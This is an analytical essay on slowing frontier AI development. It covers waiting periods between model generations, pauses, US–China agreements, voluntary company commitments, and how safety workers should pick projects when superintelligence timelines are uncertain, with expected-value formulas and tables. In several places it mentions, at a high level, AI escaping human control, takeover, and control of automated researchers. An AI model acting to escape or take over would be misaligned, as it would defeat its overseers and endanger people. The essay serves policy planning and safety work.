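Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. A government agency could then extend the wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this proposal with the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. Lifland gives the Project's own estimates.

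| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The two sets of estimates are similar, but they aren't independent because both rely on the Project's modelling. Both also assume that the companies keep waiting throughout the takeoff. The Project's estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

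Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In a more generous calculation, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that AI needs six more generations to escape human control and that no progress happens during the waits. A 14-day wait per generation would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate.

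A waiting period also needs a precise starting point, because companies improve models continually. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company file a short digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait might be 10 days at first and later rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise in large groups of agents, take longer to discover.

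### What a delay does to the odds

If a slowdown postpones superintelligence by *s* years, a project that takes *d* years effectively has *s* years less work to do before the original deadline. With a median arrival time of *m* years, the chance of finishing in time becomes:

P(in time) = 2^(−(*d* − *s*)/*m*)

The project here is the same law that takes 3.5 years, and *m* is the fast scenario's 1.25 years.

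| Slowdown | Delay to superintelligence | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14% |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, as modelled | 2–3 days | 14% |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 15% |
| Six weeks in which all progress stops | 42 days | 15% |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 17% |
| A full year's delay | 1 year | 25% |

The modelled delay gives an improvement of about 0.05 percentage points. This estimate is generous because the table is based on the assumption that a delay to dangerous capabilities at one company delays superintelligence everywhere. A full year's delay helps less if superintelligence is further away, raising the law's chance from 50% to 61% in the middle scenario and from 83% to 88% in the slow one.

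The slowdown also has to start before it is too late. If it starts *a* years from now, the formula becomes:

P(in time) = 2^(−max(*a*, *d* − *s*)/*m*)

A one-year delay gives the law the same 25% chance of being finished before superintelligence arrives, whether the slowdown starts now or in two years. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive within two years, one extra year wouldn't be enough to finish the law. The start date matters much more for a long slowdown. A ten-year delay gives the law a 76% chance if the slowdown starts in six months, but only 33% if it starts in two years.

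### Slowing American developers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the US government and recommends starting with the simplest. Under that option, companies would temporarily have to stop improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to run finished models (inference). Customers could keep using today's AI, and companies would still earn money from it.

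More complicated options would let research continue more slowly. The Project favours limiting how much computing power companies can use for AI research. It also discusses allowing only AI models trained at least nine months earlier to help with research, a much longer lag than Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

Limits on computing power may not slow the discovery of better methods much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made about half of them with no more than eight advanced chips. But a limit on a company's total research computing would also restrict how many experiments it could run at once. And for the improvements that needed a lot of computing power, the amount required doubled every year. A strict limit might therefore slow later research more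 than Barnett's historical examples suggest.

Amodei would rather let the government block a model that reaches a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. This avoids slowing harmless research, but somebody has to judge whether the safety measures are good enough. Lifland thinks disputes about this are unavoidable with today's methods of risk assessment, but he would still give the government the power to block models. A limit on computing power is cruder but probably easier to check.

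The AI Futures Project doesn't expect a slowdown by the United States alone to be enough, because it thinks many years are needed and the American lead over China is much shorter. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Even if the United States could use up a full year's lead without losing anything else, the 3.5-year law would have only a 25% chance of being finished in time in the fast scenario.

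Lifland therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the government tried to slow China down. The Project calls this fallback Plan B.

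### Plan A

Plan A in *AI 2040* is the agreement that AI Futures Project hopes for. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and companies then improve their models slowly enough that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The Project describes two unusual mechanisms for keeping the agreement stable.

The first is complete transparency about AI research. Companies publish their methods, which lets governments see what is happening and enforce the rules. It also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, which addresses the danger that one company aligns its AI and then uses an army of superintelligences to take power. But the published methods would also help anyone running a secret project.

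The second mechanism is *mutually assured compute destruction*. Each side could destroy the other's AI computing power, so neither would expect to gain by breaking the agreement. Like nuclear deterrence, it works only if each side believes the threat and doesn't mistake an accident for an attack.

Plan A assumes that both governments become alarmed while AI is still weak enough to control, that inspectors keep track of nearly all advanced chips, that hidden projects advance slowly, and that alignment researchers make good use of the extra decade. The Project examines covert projects and the possible decline of the deal in separate supplements. It says that even in its scenario, the plan succeeds imperfectly and only just in time. It calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction, and compares the difficulty of planning for superhuman AI to that of working out how to fight a third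 world war.

Without the deal, companies in the scenario would have fully automated AI research in 2030, a year after the two governments signed. The forecasters' newer date for that automation is 2027, so a deal with the same one-year margin would have to start in 2026. In the fast scenario, superintelligence has about a two-in-three chance of arriving before 2029, and a ten-year delay can't help if it starts after superintelligence arrives.

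A more restrictive alternative is the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, which the Project calls Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development until it could continue safely, while people kept access to current, safe applications. The treaty would restrict research as well as large training runs. Unlike Plan A, it wouldn't require anyone to judge how fast companies can safely advance, but governments and companies would have to give up more at the start.

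### Competitors and China

If one careful company stops, a less careful one may reach superintelligence first. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this by supposing an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if another company does. With those figures, stopping alone seems likely to reduce the chance of a good outcome.

Supporters of SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness") hope that if one company stops, it would alarm others enough to change what they do. Scott Alexander argued against this strategy in November, while Häggström, Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended it. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do.

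The disagreement depends partly on how likely the alarm is to work. Suppose that a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and call the probability that stopping alone causes one *p*. Stopping is then the better choice if:

95% × *p* + 60% × (1 − *p*) > 80%

This requires *p* to be above 57%. But the comparison assumes that Anthropic will win the race if it continues. If it has only an even chance of winning, continuing gives a 70% chance of a good outcome, and *p* only needs to be above 29%. People who also distrust Anthropic's safety measures would set an even lower threshold.

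China raises the same problem on a larger scale, since American rules don't bind Chinese companies. Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has room to take reasonable precautions, and supports three bills that Amodei backs to tighten chip controls. But tighter controls could also make China less willing to negotiate, so the United States might have to offer something in return for an agreement.

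A pause won't reassure China if it looks like a commercial tactic. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before it called in June for leading laboratories to slow or pause development. The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to discuss AI safety. Amodei welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with China, and IFP suggests that the two countries jointly develop guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, though neither measure would slow development by itself.

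### Theft and a later jump

If a country pauses AI development, spies may erase its lead by stealing its models, even if rivals don't catch up through research. Pausing doesn't protect existing models, and securing them against the most capable states may take years. Anthropic's six weeks therefore allow time for security improvements but not a complete solution. But faster development gives spies more valuable models to steal before the security is ready. Plan A partly avoids this problem by publishing research methods, though the weights of powerful models would still need protection.

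A pause can also make later progress more sudden. Companies might keep buying chips and developing better methods, then use them all at once when the pause ends. Researchers would have no intermediate models to study, so the next model could have abilities they had never seen in a weaker form. This is one reason annawang's proposal restricts the use of new models rather than the training of their successors.

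The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. If companies make up four months after a one-year pause, superintelligence arrives only eight months later than it otherwise would, and the 3.5-year law has a 21% chance of being ready in time instead of 25%. Limiting research and the growth of computing power during the pause reduces the catch-up, and governments could also lift the limits gradually. Both measures make the rules harder to enforce than a simple ban on large training runs.

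### The cost of waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Many people could therefore die if AI is delayed. Pausing only the development of more capable models would keep some of the benefits, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the risk. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would, on average, save more lives than were lost by waiting if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points. This calculation counts only people alive today and treats all deaths as equally bad. Someone who thinks an extra year would barely affect the risk could still reasonably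 oppose the delay.

The extra time also has to be useful. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had then. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks one or two more years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that Amodei's proposed waiting period wouldn't gain that much time.

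A pause helps a project only if people use the time to work on it. If officials spend six months of a one-year delay arguing about who should draft a law, they gain only six months, and the law's chance of being finished in time rises to 19% instead of 25%. Governments and companies should therefore assign and fund the work before they slow AI development.

### What voluntary promises are worth

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The organisers of November's statement against Anthropic cited the removal as evidence that the company wasn't safe.

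That argument may be sound, but it applied just as well in 2023. The promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic dropped it as AI was becoming capable enough for it to matter. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed pretraining without having promised to, so dropping the promise doesn't mean it will never slow down. But a planner can't count a promise as extra time if the company can withdraw it when keeping it becomes expensive. If a promised one-year delay has an even chance of happening, the 3.5-year law has about a 20% chance of finishing in time, halfway between the figures with and without the delay.

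Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it believed it couldn't build AI safely, but the company alone would decide when that point had come. A promise is more reliable if it includes a measurement that outsiders can check and if breaking it has consequences for the company. A promise to stop is also easier to keep if competitors have to stop too, which is why Amodei now wants legislation.

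OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, was published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also consider it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Without an agreed way to measure the gap between AI and people, developers can't use the proposal to determine when to stop.

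### Pausing before the public is ready

Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. But most voters don't yet treat AI as a priority, and a government that pauses without their support may soon have to give in to companies and investors who want to resume. On Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed whether the public would understand a pause now.

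If AI research is more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, as Kokotajlo expects, waiting for most people to see the danger for themselves could mean acting too late to prevent it. If full automation instead comes around 2040, Erdil's median forecast, there is probably time to gather stronger evidence and build support. An early pause might then end before the most dangerous systems existed, and make it harder to persuade people to accept another.

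The best time for a slowdown also depends on what the extra time is for. Laws and treaties benefit from an early slowdown because they take a long time to negotiate, whatever AI can do. Alignment researchers may gain more from a later slowdown, when AI can do more of their research.

Governments can prepare for a pause before deciding to have one. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies called for tools to pace development, and OpenAI agreed that the world might need to slow AI at some point. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, warns that without preparation, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse means to do so. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the statement, cautioned that a badly implemented slowdown could make things worse. Officials could test inspections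 and draft an emergency order now, while mistakes are still easy to correct.

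## Choosing what to work on when arrival dates are uncertain

People who spend 2027 preparing for a pause can't spend the same months training researchers or testing models. Because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, they have to choose between projects by comparing what each would achieve under different arrival dates.

### Two projects compared

For each arrival scenario, multiply the probability of the scenario by the chance that the project would finish in time and by the good it would then do. Adding up the results gives the project's expected value:

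expected value = Σ P(scenario) × P(in time, given the scenario) × value

Suppose project A takes six months and does 1 unit of good, while project B takes 3.5 years and does 3 units. A could be a set of tests for dangerous behaviour, and B a law with working enforcement. The table uses the fast, middle and slow scenarios from the pooled forecasts.

| Project | Fast | Middle | Slow | Equal weights |
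|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: six months, worth 1 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| B: 3.5 years, worth 3 | 0.43 | 1.50 | 2.49 | 1.47 |

B is worth more overall, although A is clearly better in the fast scenario. If the remaining probability is split equally between the other two scenarios, A comes out ahead only when the fast scenario's probability exceeds about 76%. Raising that probability from 33% to 50% would be a large change, but B would still be worth more, at 1.21 to A's 0.85. A planner who calculates the break-even probability in advance can ignore most news about timelines.

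Within a single scenario with a median arrival time of *m* years, a project that takes three years longer than another has to do 2^(3/*m*) times as much good to be the better choice. This factor is 5.3 in the fast scenario, 1.8 in the middle one and 1.2 in the slow one.

### What the example leaves out

The example ignores what people do after they finish project A. If they could complete seven such projects in a row, the projects would be worth 4.6 in total with equal weights and would beat B in every scenario. So B is the better choice only if good six-month projects are scarce, or if most of B's 3.5 years is waiting for legislators and officials while the staff do other work.

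The example also treats B as worthless until it is finished. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, thinks people often make this mistake. Elmore leads the protest group PauseAI US and has seen people give up projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse. If B delivered a seventh of its value every six months, it would be worth 1.15 in the fast scenario and would beat A even there. A protest movement may work like this, since each protest can attract some attention, but an unfinished law usually achieves nothing.

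A project's value probably depends on when superintelligence arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines *leverage* as the good that a strategy would do in a particular scenario. People who agree about the dates can still choose different work because they disagree about leverage.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

If superintelligence arrives early, few people will have had the chance to work on safety, so each of them matters more. They also know which companies, politicians and kinds of AI they have to deal with, whereas for 2040 they can only guess. Someone who works on urgent projects now can still start a long one in 2029 if AI progress turns out to be slow, but nobody will be able to go back and do the urgent work of 2027.

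Early arrival may also account for most of the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% in the fast scenario, 10% in the middle one and 5% in the slow one. If the scenarios are weighted equally, the fast one accounts for 73% of the total risk. If a project's benefit in each scenario is proportional to the risk there, A and B have almost exactly the same value.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, makes the strongest statement of this view. Writing eight days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Jurkovic puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. In many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment during the takeoff, avoiding catastrophe would then require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical safety workers are following plans that are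 unlikely to pay off that soon, and should probably switch to one of three others:

- persuading AI companies to pause or slow down sharply without government involvement
- getting California to impose a pause or aggressive pacing, through a law or an executive order
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration to do the same, if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens within six months

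Jurkovic wants technical people outside the AI companies to measure AI progress, the automation of research and how companies divide up their computing power, because a pause would require those measurements. They should also investigate incidents from inside the companies, and company staff should give them access and time. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on aligning and controlling the first automated researchers, in case no pause comes.

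The first route is the fastest because a company can change its training schedule within days. But a delay at one company does little, and Jurkovic's version lacks the government support that Amodei thinks wider coordination needs. At best, this route will probably produce a series of small delays, better security, and more access for outside assessors.

California matters because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. The state took 265 days to pass SB 53, a disclosure law, and a pause would meet far more opposition. Law360's *Becerra Wins Calif. Governor's Race With Legal Fights Ahead* predicts new court battles between the state and the Trump administration after November's election, and lawyers are watching AI policy among other subjects. An executive order would avoid the legislature, but a court might rule that a governor has no power to stop a private company's research.

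Getting a pause through Washington depends on a severe enough incident, which campaigners can't bring about. If such an incident has a 20% chance of happening in the next six months, and a 25% chance of leading to a pause if it does, this route has a 5% chance of success. Preparing for this route is still worthwhile, because Congress has passed emergency laws within weeks when someone already had a draft.

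Jurkovic's argument requires only that these routes be better than what people are doing now, even if none is likely to succeed. That is plausible for the next few people who switch, but less so for most of the field, because the hundredth lobbyist in Sacramento will achieve much less than the fifth.

Jurkovic's changing forecast is another reason not to move everyone at once. In December 2024, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* gave a median of 2027 for AGI (defined as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022) and advised readers to "speedrun everything". In February 2026, Jurkovic added a note to the essay moving the median to the end of 2029, because the predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. In November, Jurkovic moved it back to the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment. Someone who rebuilt their plans around each date would have changed direction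 twice in nine months. The latest date has the best evidence behind it, but it could change again before a year-long plan is finished.

The 2024 essay makes a useful correction to the expected-value formula. It advises researchers outside the companies to multiply the importance of their work by the probability that a company will use it. A safety method with a one-in-ten chance of adoption is worth a tenth of what it would be worth if adoption were certain, however quickly the researchers finish it.

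### The case against

The Forethought note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It sets aside how likely each date is and considers only how much good people could do in each world. METR's assessment, which came ten months later, therefore changes how likely each scenario seems but doesn't refute the note's argument.

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027. A very early takeoff makes it more likely that a few people will seize power, while a very late one gives China and other authoritarian governments more influence. On these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as reducing it by 1.3–1.5 points in the 2027 world.

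Later dates also give people time to build up money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. Each extra person would do less good if governments and other funders had also taken up the problem by then.

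Forethought concludes that researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably concentrate on early arrival dates, because skilled people will be the scarce resource. It says funders should look further ahead, since spending tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two is hard. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively plan for arrival more than ten years away.

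The underlying estimates are guesses, and Forethought calls the note rough. A 30–50% difference between worlds is also small compared with differences in the chance of finishing. Project B is nearly six times as likely to finish in time in the slow scenario as in the fast one. When choosing between a short project and a long one, duration will usually matter more than Forethought's adjustment.

Ord's *Broad Timelines* defends long projects more directly. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years, and he puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five. A book that needs five years to have an impact therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

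That calculation depends heavily on the forecast. Under the equal mixture of scenarios, a five-year project has only a 40% chance of finishing before superintelligence, so it has to do about 2.2 times as much good as a six-month project to be the better choice. Some projects easily exceed that ratio. Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, now has more than 10,000 members. But judging slow projects by examples like this leaves out the ones that failed.

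Ord recommends that governments and academics hedge much more against early arrival. He suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival. Jurkovic believes almost the opposite about the non-technical part of the field. They differ partly because Ord is considering projects that pay off within about three years, while Jurkovic is considering projects that pay off within one. Neither has counted how many people work on what, and a simple survey could settle much of the disagreement within a few weeks.

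How much a project helps also depends on how much it can reduce the risk, so work on the fast scenario doesn't necessarily do more good just because the risk there is high. Mowshowitz says he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. If safety work could lower the chance of catastrophe only from 90% to 89% in that case, but from 30% to 25% if superintelligence arrived later, work aimed at a later arrival would do five times as much good. Jurkovic would answer that urgent work should therefore aim at a pause, which would turn an early arrival into a later one.

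Much of the dispute over what to work on comes from looking for one answer for everybody. People who accept the same forecast can be right to choose different work, because their influence comes at different times. An engineer at Anthropic or an official who already advises the governor of California has influence now that may be gone by 2030, while a first-year student has almost none now but could have a lot by 2035.

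### Policies that pay off only if arrival is early

A government that wrongly assumes powerful AI will arrive early can burden everyone with its policies, while a campaigner who makes the same mistake mostly wastes their own time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described this worry in March 2025 in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter. He expected powerful AI to arrive soon, probably during the current presidential term, but had so far recommended only policies that would help whenever it came, such as independent testing of models, better monitoring of the economy, more electricity generation and better security at AI companies.

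Clark thought these would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027. But the stronger measures would be costly mistakes if it didn't:

- Extreme security would make work at AI companies miserable and slow, and the companies might later abandon it.
- Compulsory testing by outsiders before release would add friction and could provoke a backlash like the one against California's SB 1047.
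- Loud warnings about a particular misuse could leave officials deaf to later warnings if nothing happened, and could also give criminals ideas.

Let *p* be the chance of early arrival, *G* the gain from the measure if arrival is early, and *R* the cost of having adopted it if arrival is late. The measure is worth adopting if:

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

Under the equal mixture, the chance of superintelligence by December 2028 is 37%, so the rule is worth adopting only if the gain is at least 1.7 times the cost. Someone who is sure of the slow scenario would require a gain of nine times the cost. If the rule would work and the gain is preventing a serious chance of human extinction, that gain would easily exceed nine times the cost of delaying product releases by a month.

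Governments can also reduce *R*. A testing law that expires at the end of 2029 unless legislators renew it is much less of a burden in the slow scenario than a permanent law, and it protects people just as well in the fast scenario. Loud public warnings are harder to limit in this way, because if campaigners say there is a one-in-five chance of disaster next year, many listeners will remember only that they predicted a disaster.

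### A test for any plan

Mowshowitz sets two conditions for a good plan. It should not presume that it has more time than would be left if the decisive events happened in 2027. It should also not presume that they will happen in 2027 and fail without a fallback if they don't. For a particular project, these become two questions:

- If superintelligence arrives in early 2028, will the plan have achieved something useful by then?
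- If it hasn't arrived by 2032, will the plan still have money, staff, credibility and a purpose?

Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, would make the first condition much stricter. He argues that because the whole world is at stake, the deadline for a treaty banning superintelligence should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. In January 2026, he estimated that this date would fall within the year. This is a good reason to start at once, but a poor rule for choosing projects, because someone who had dropped everything that couldn't finish in 2026 would now have lost a year on projects that could finish in 2027.

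Mowshowitz's first condition is also too harsh when applied strictly to single projects, since project B fails it and is still worth more than project A. It makes more sense to apply both conditions to an organisation's work as a whole, and to use them on a single project mainly to find improvements that take little effort.

| Plan | Chance of finishing in the fast scenario | Risk if arrival is later | Useful change |
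|---|---|---|---|
| A one-year study of how AI affects programmers | 57% | The results describe obsolete models | Publish first results after four months, and let others reuse the tests |
| A state bill introduced in January 2027 that binds from January 2028 | 55%, if it passes | Its technical thresholds go out of date | Make it bind on signature, and let an agency revise the thresholds |
| A four-year doctorate in AI safety | 11% | Few, beyond a change of research field | Do useful work during the degree |

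The study is easy to improve. If the researchers published interim results after four months, those results would have an 83% chance of coming out in time in the fast scenario. They would be less certain than the final results, but the full study could correct them. If the researchers build tests that others can run on each new model, the study also meets the second condition, because its method stays useful after its first findings are out of date.

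If the state bill passed in September and took effect immediately, its chance of being in time in the fast scenario would rise from 55% to 64%. A California bill needs a two-thirds vote to do that, so sponsors might have to weaken the text to win the extra votes. Weakening it is worth considering only if the bill would still change what companies do in 2027.

The doctorate fails the first condition, but it may still be a good choice. Replying to Elmore, Todd estimated that building up skills, an organisation or a movement can give people about ten times as much influence later. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, someone who finishes the degree before superintelligence arrives can still expect as many working years before it as they could when they started. In the fast scenario, a tenfold gain and an 11% chance of finishing in time multiply their expected impact by about 1.1.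 In the slow scenario, the degree multiplies it by 8. If training makes them only three times as effective, the fast figure drops to about 0.3. A tenfold gain is rare, so something shorter is probably better for most people. A three-month course that places people in jobs that are already vacant has an 87% chance of finishing in time in the fast scenario.

People can also do useful work during the four years of a doctorate. Elmore organised students while doing one, and thinks people who rule it out are wrong to assume they can't have any impact until they finish.

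### Signs that should change a plan

Elmore argues that a plan that changes with every new forecast was too fragile to begin with. This argument largely holds for a campaign for a pause, whose demand is the same whether superintelligence is two years away or five. According to Patel, even Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the world needs a plan that makes sense, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty.

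Other choices do depend on the date. In the replies to Elmore, one commenter points out that the date determines whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions and when philanthropists should spend their money. Another notes that someone who wants to specialise in influencing one party should favour Republicans if the decisions will come before January 2029. Even a pause campaign has to decide how fast to spend its funds.

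Checking every few months is probably often enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to revise their forecasts quarterly, and few projects can change direction more often than that without losing more than they gain. It also helps to write down beforehand which observations would matter.

| Sign | Direction | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors inside a second company also find that progress has doubled | Earlier | Move staff to work that pays off within a year |
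| A company lets AI direct most of its research | Earlier | Put controls on automated researchers ahead of new theory |
| Companies stop giving assessors access | Unclear, and harder to track | Push for legal access, and stop relying on voluntary data |
| Anthropic's capability scores return to their pre-October 2025 pace for three quarters | Later | Restart projects that take three to five years |
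| Governments agree on a slowdown that they can check | Later | Use the time for treaties and basic research |

In March 2025 Todd predicted that progress would continue through 2028 because pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for running agents would all keep producing gains. So far they have. If two of the four stopped, that would be a much better reason to expect a later arrival date than one disappointing model would be.

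Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposes that if 2028 feels basically like June 2025, people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Committing to this in advance is sensible, because people who always expect AGI to be just around the corner may never notice that they were wrong. But Valentine concedes that "basically like it does today" is hard to define, so two people could disagree about whether the condition had been met. Mowshowitz offers a milestone that is easier to check. He would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

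The absence of superintelligence should, on its own, change plans only gradually. Starting from equal weights, a year without it lowers the fast scenario's weight from 33% to about 25%, and a second year lowers it to 17%. A planner with no other evidence by December 2028 should still give the fast scenario about a one-in-six chance and keep some urgent work going.
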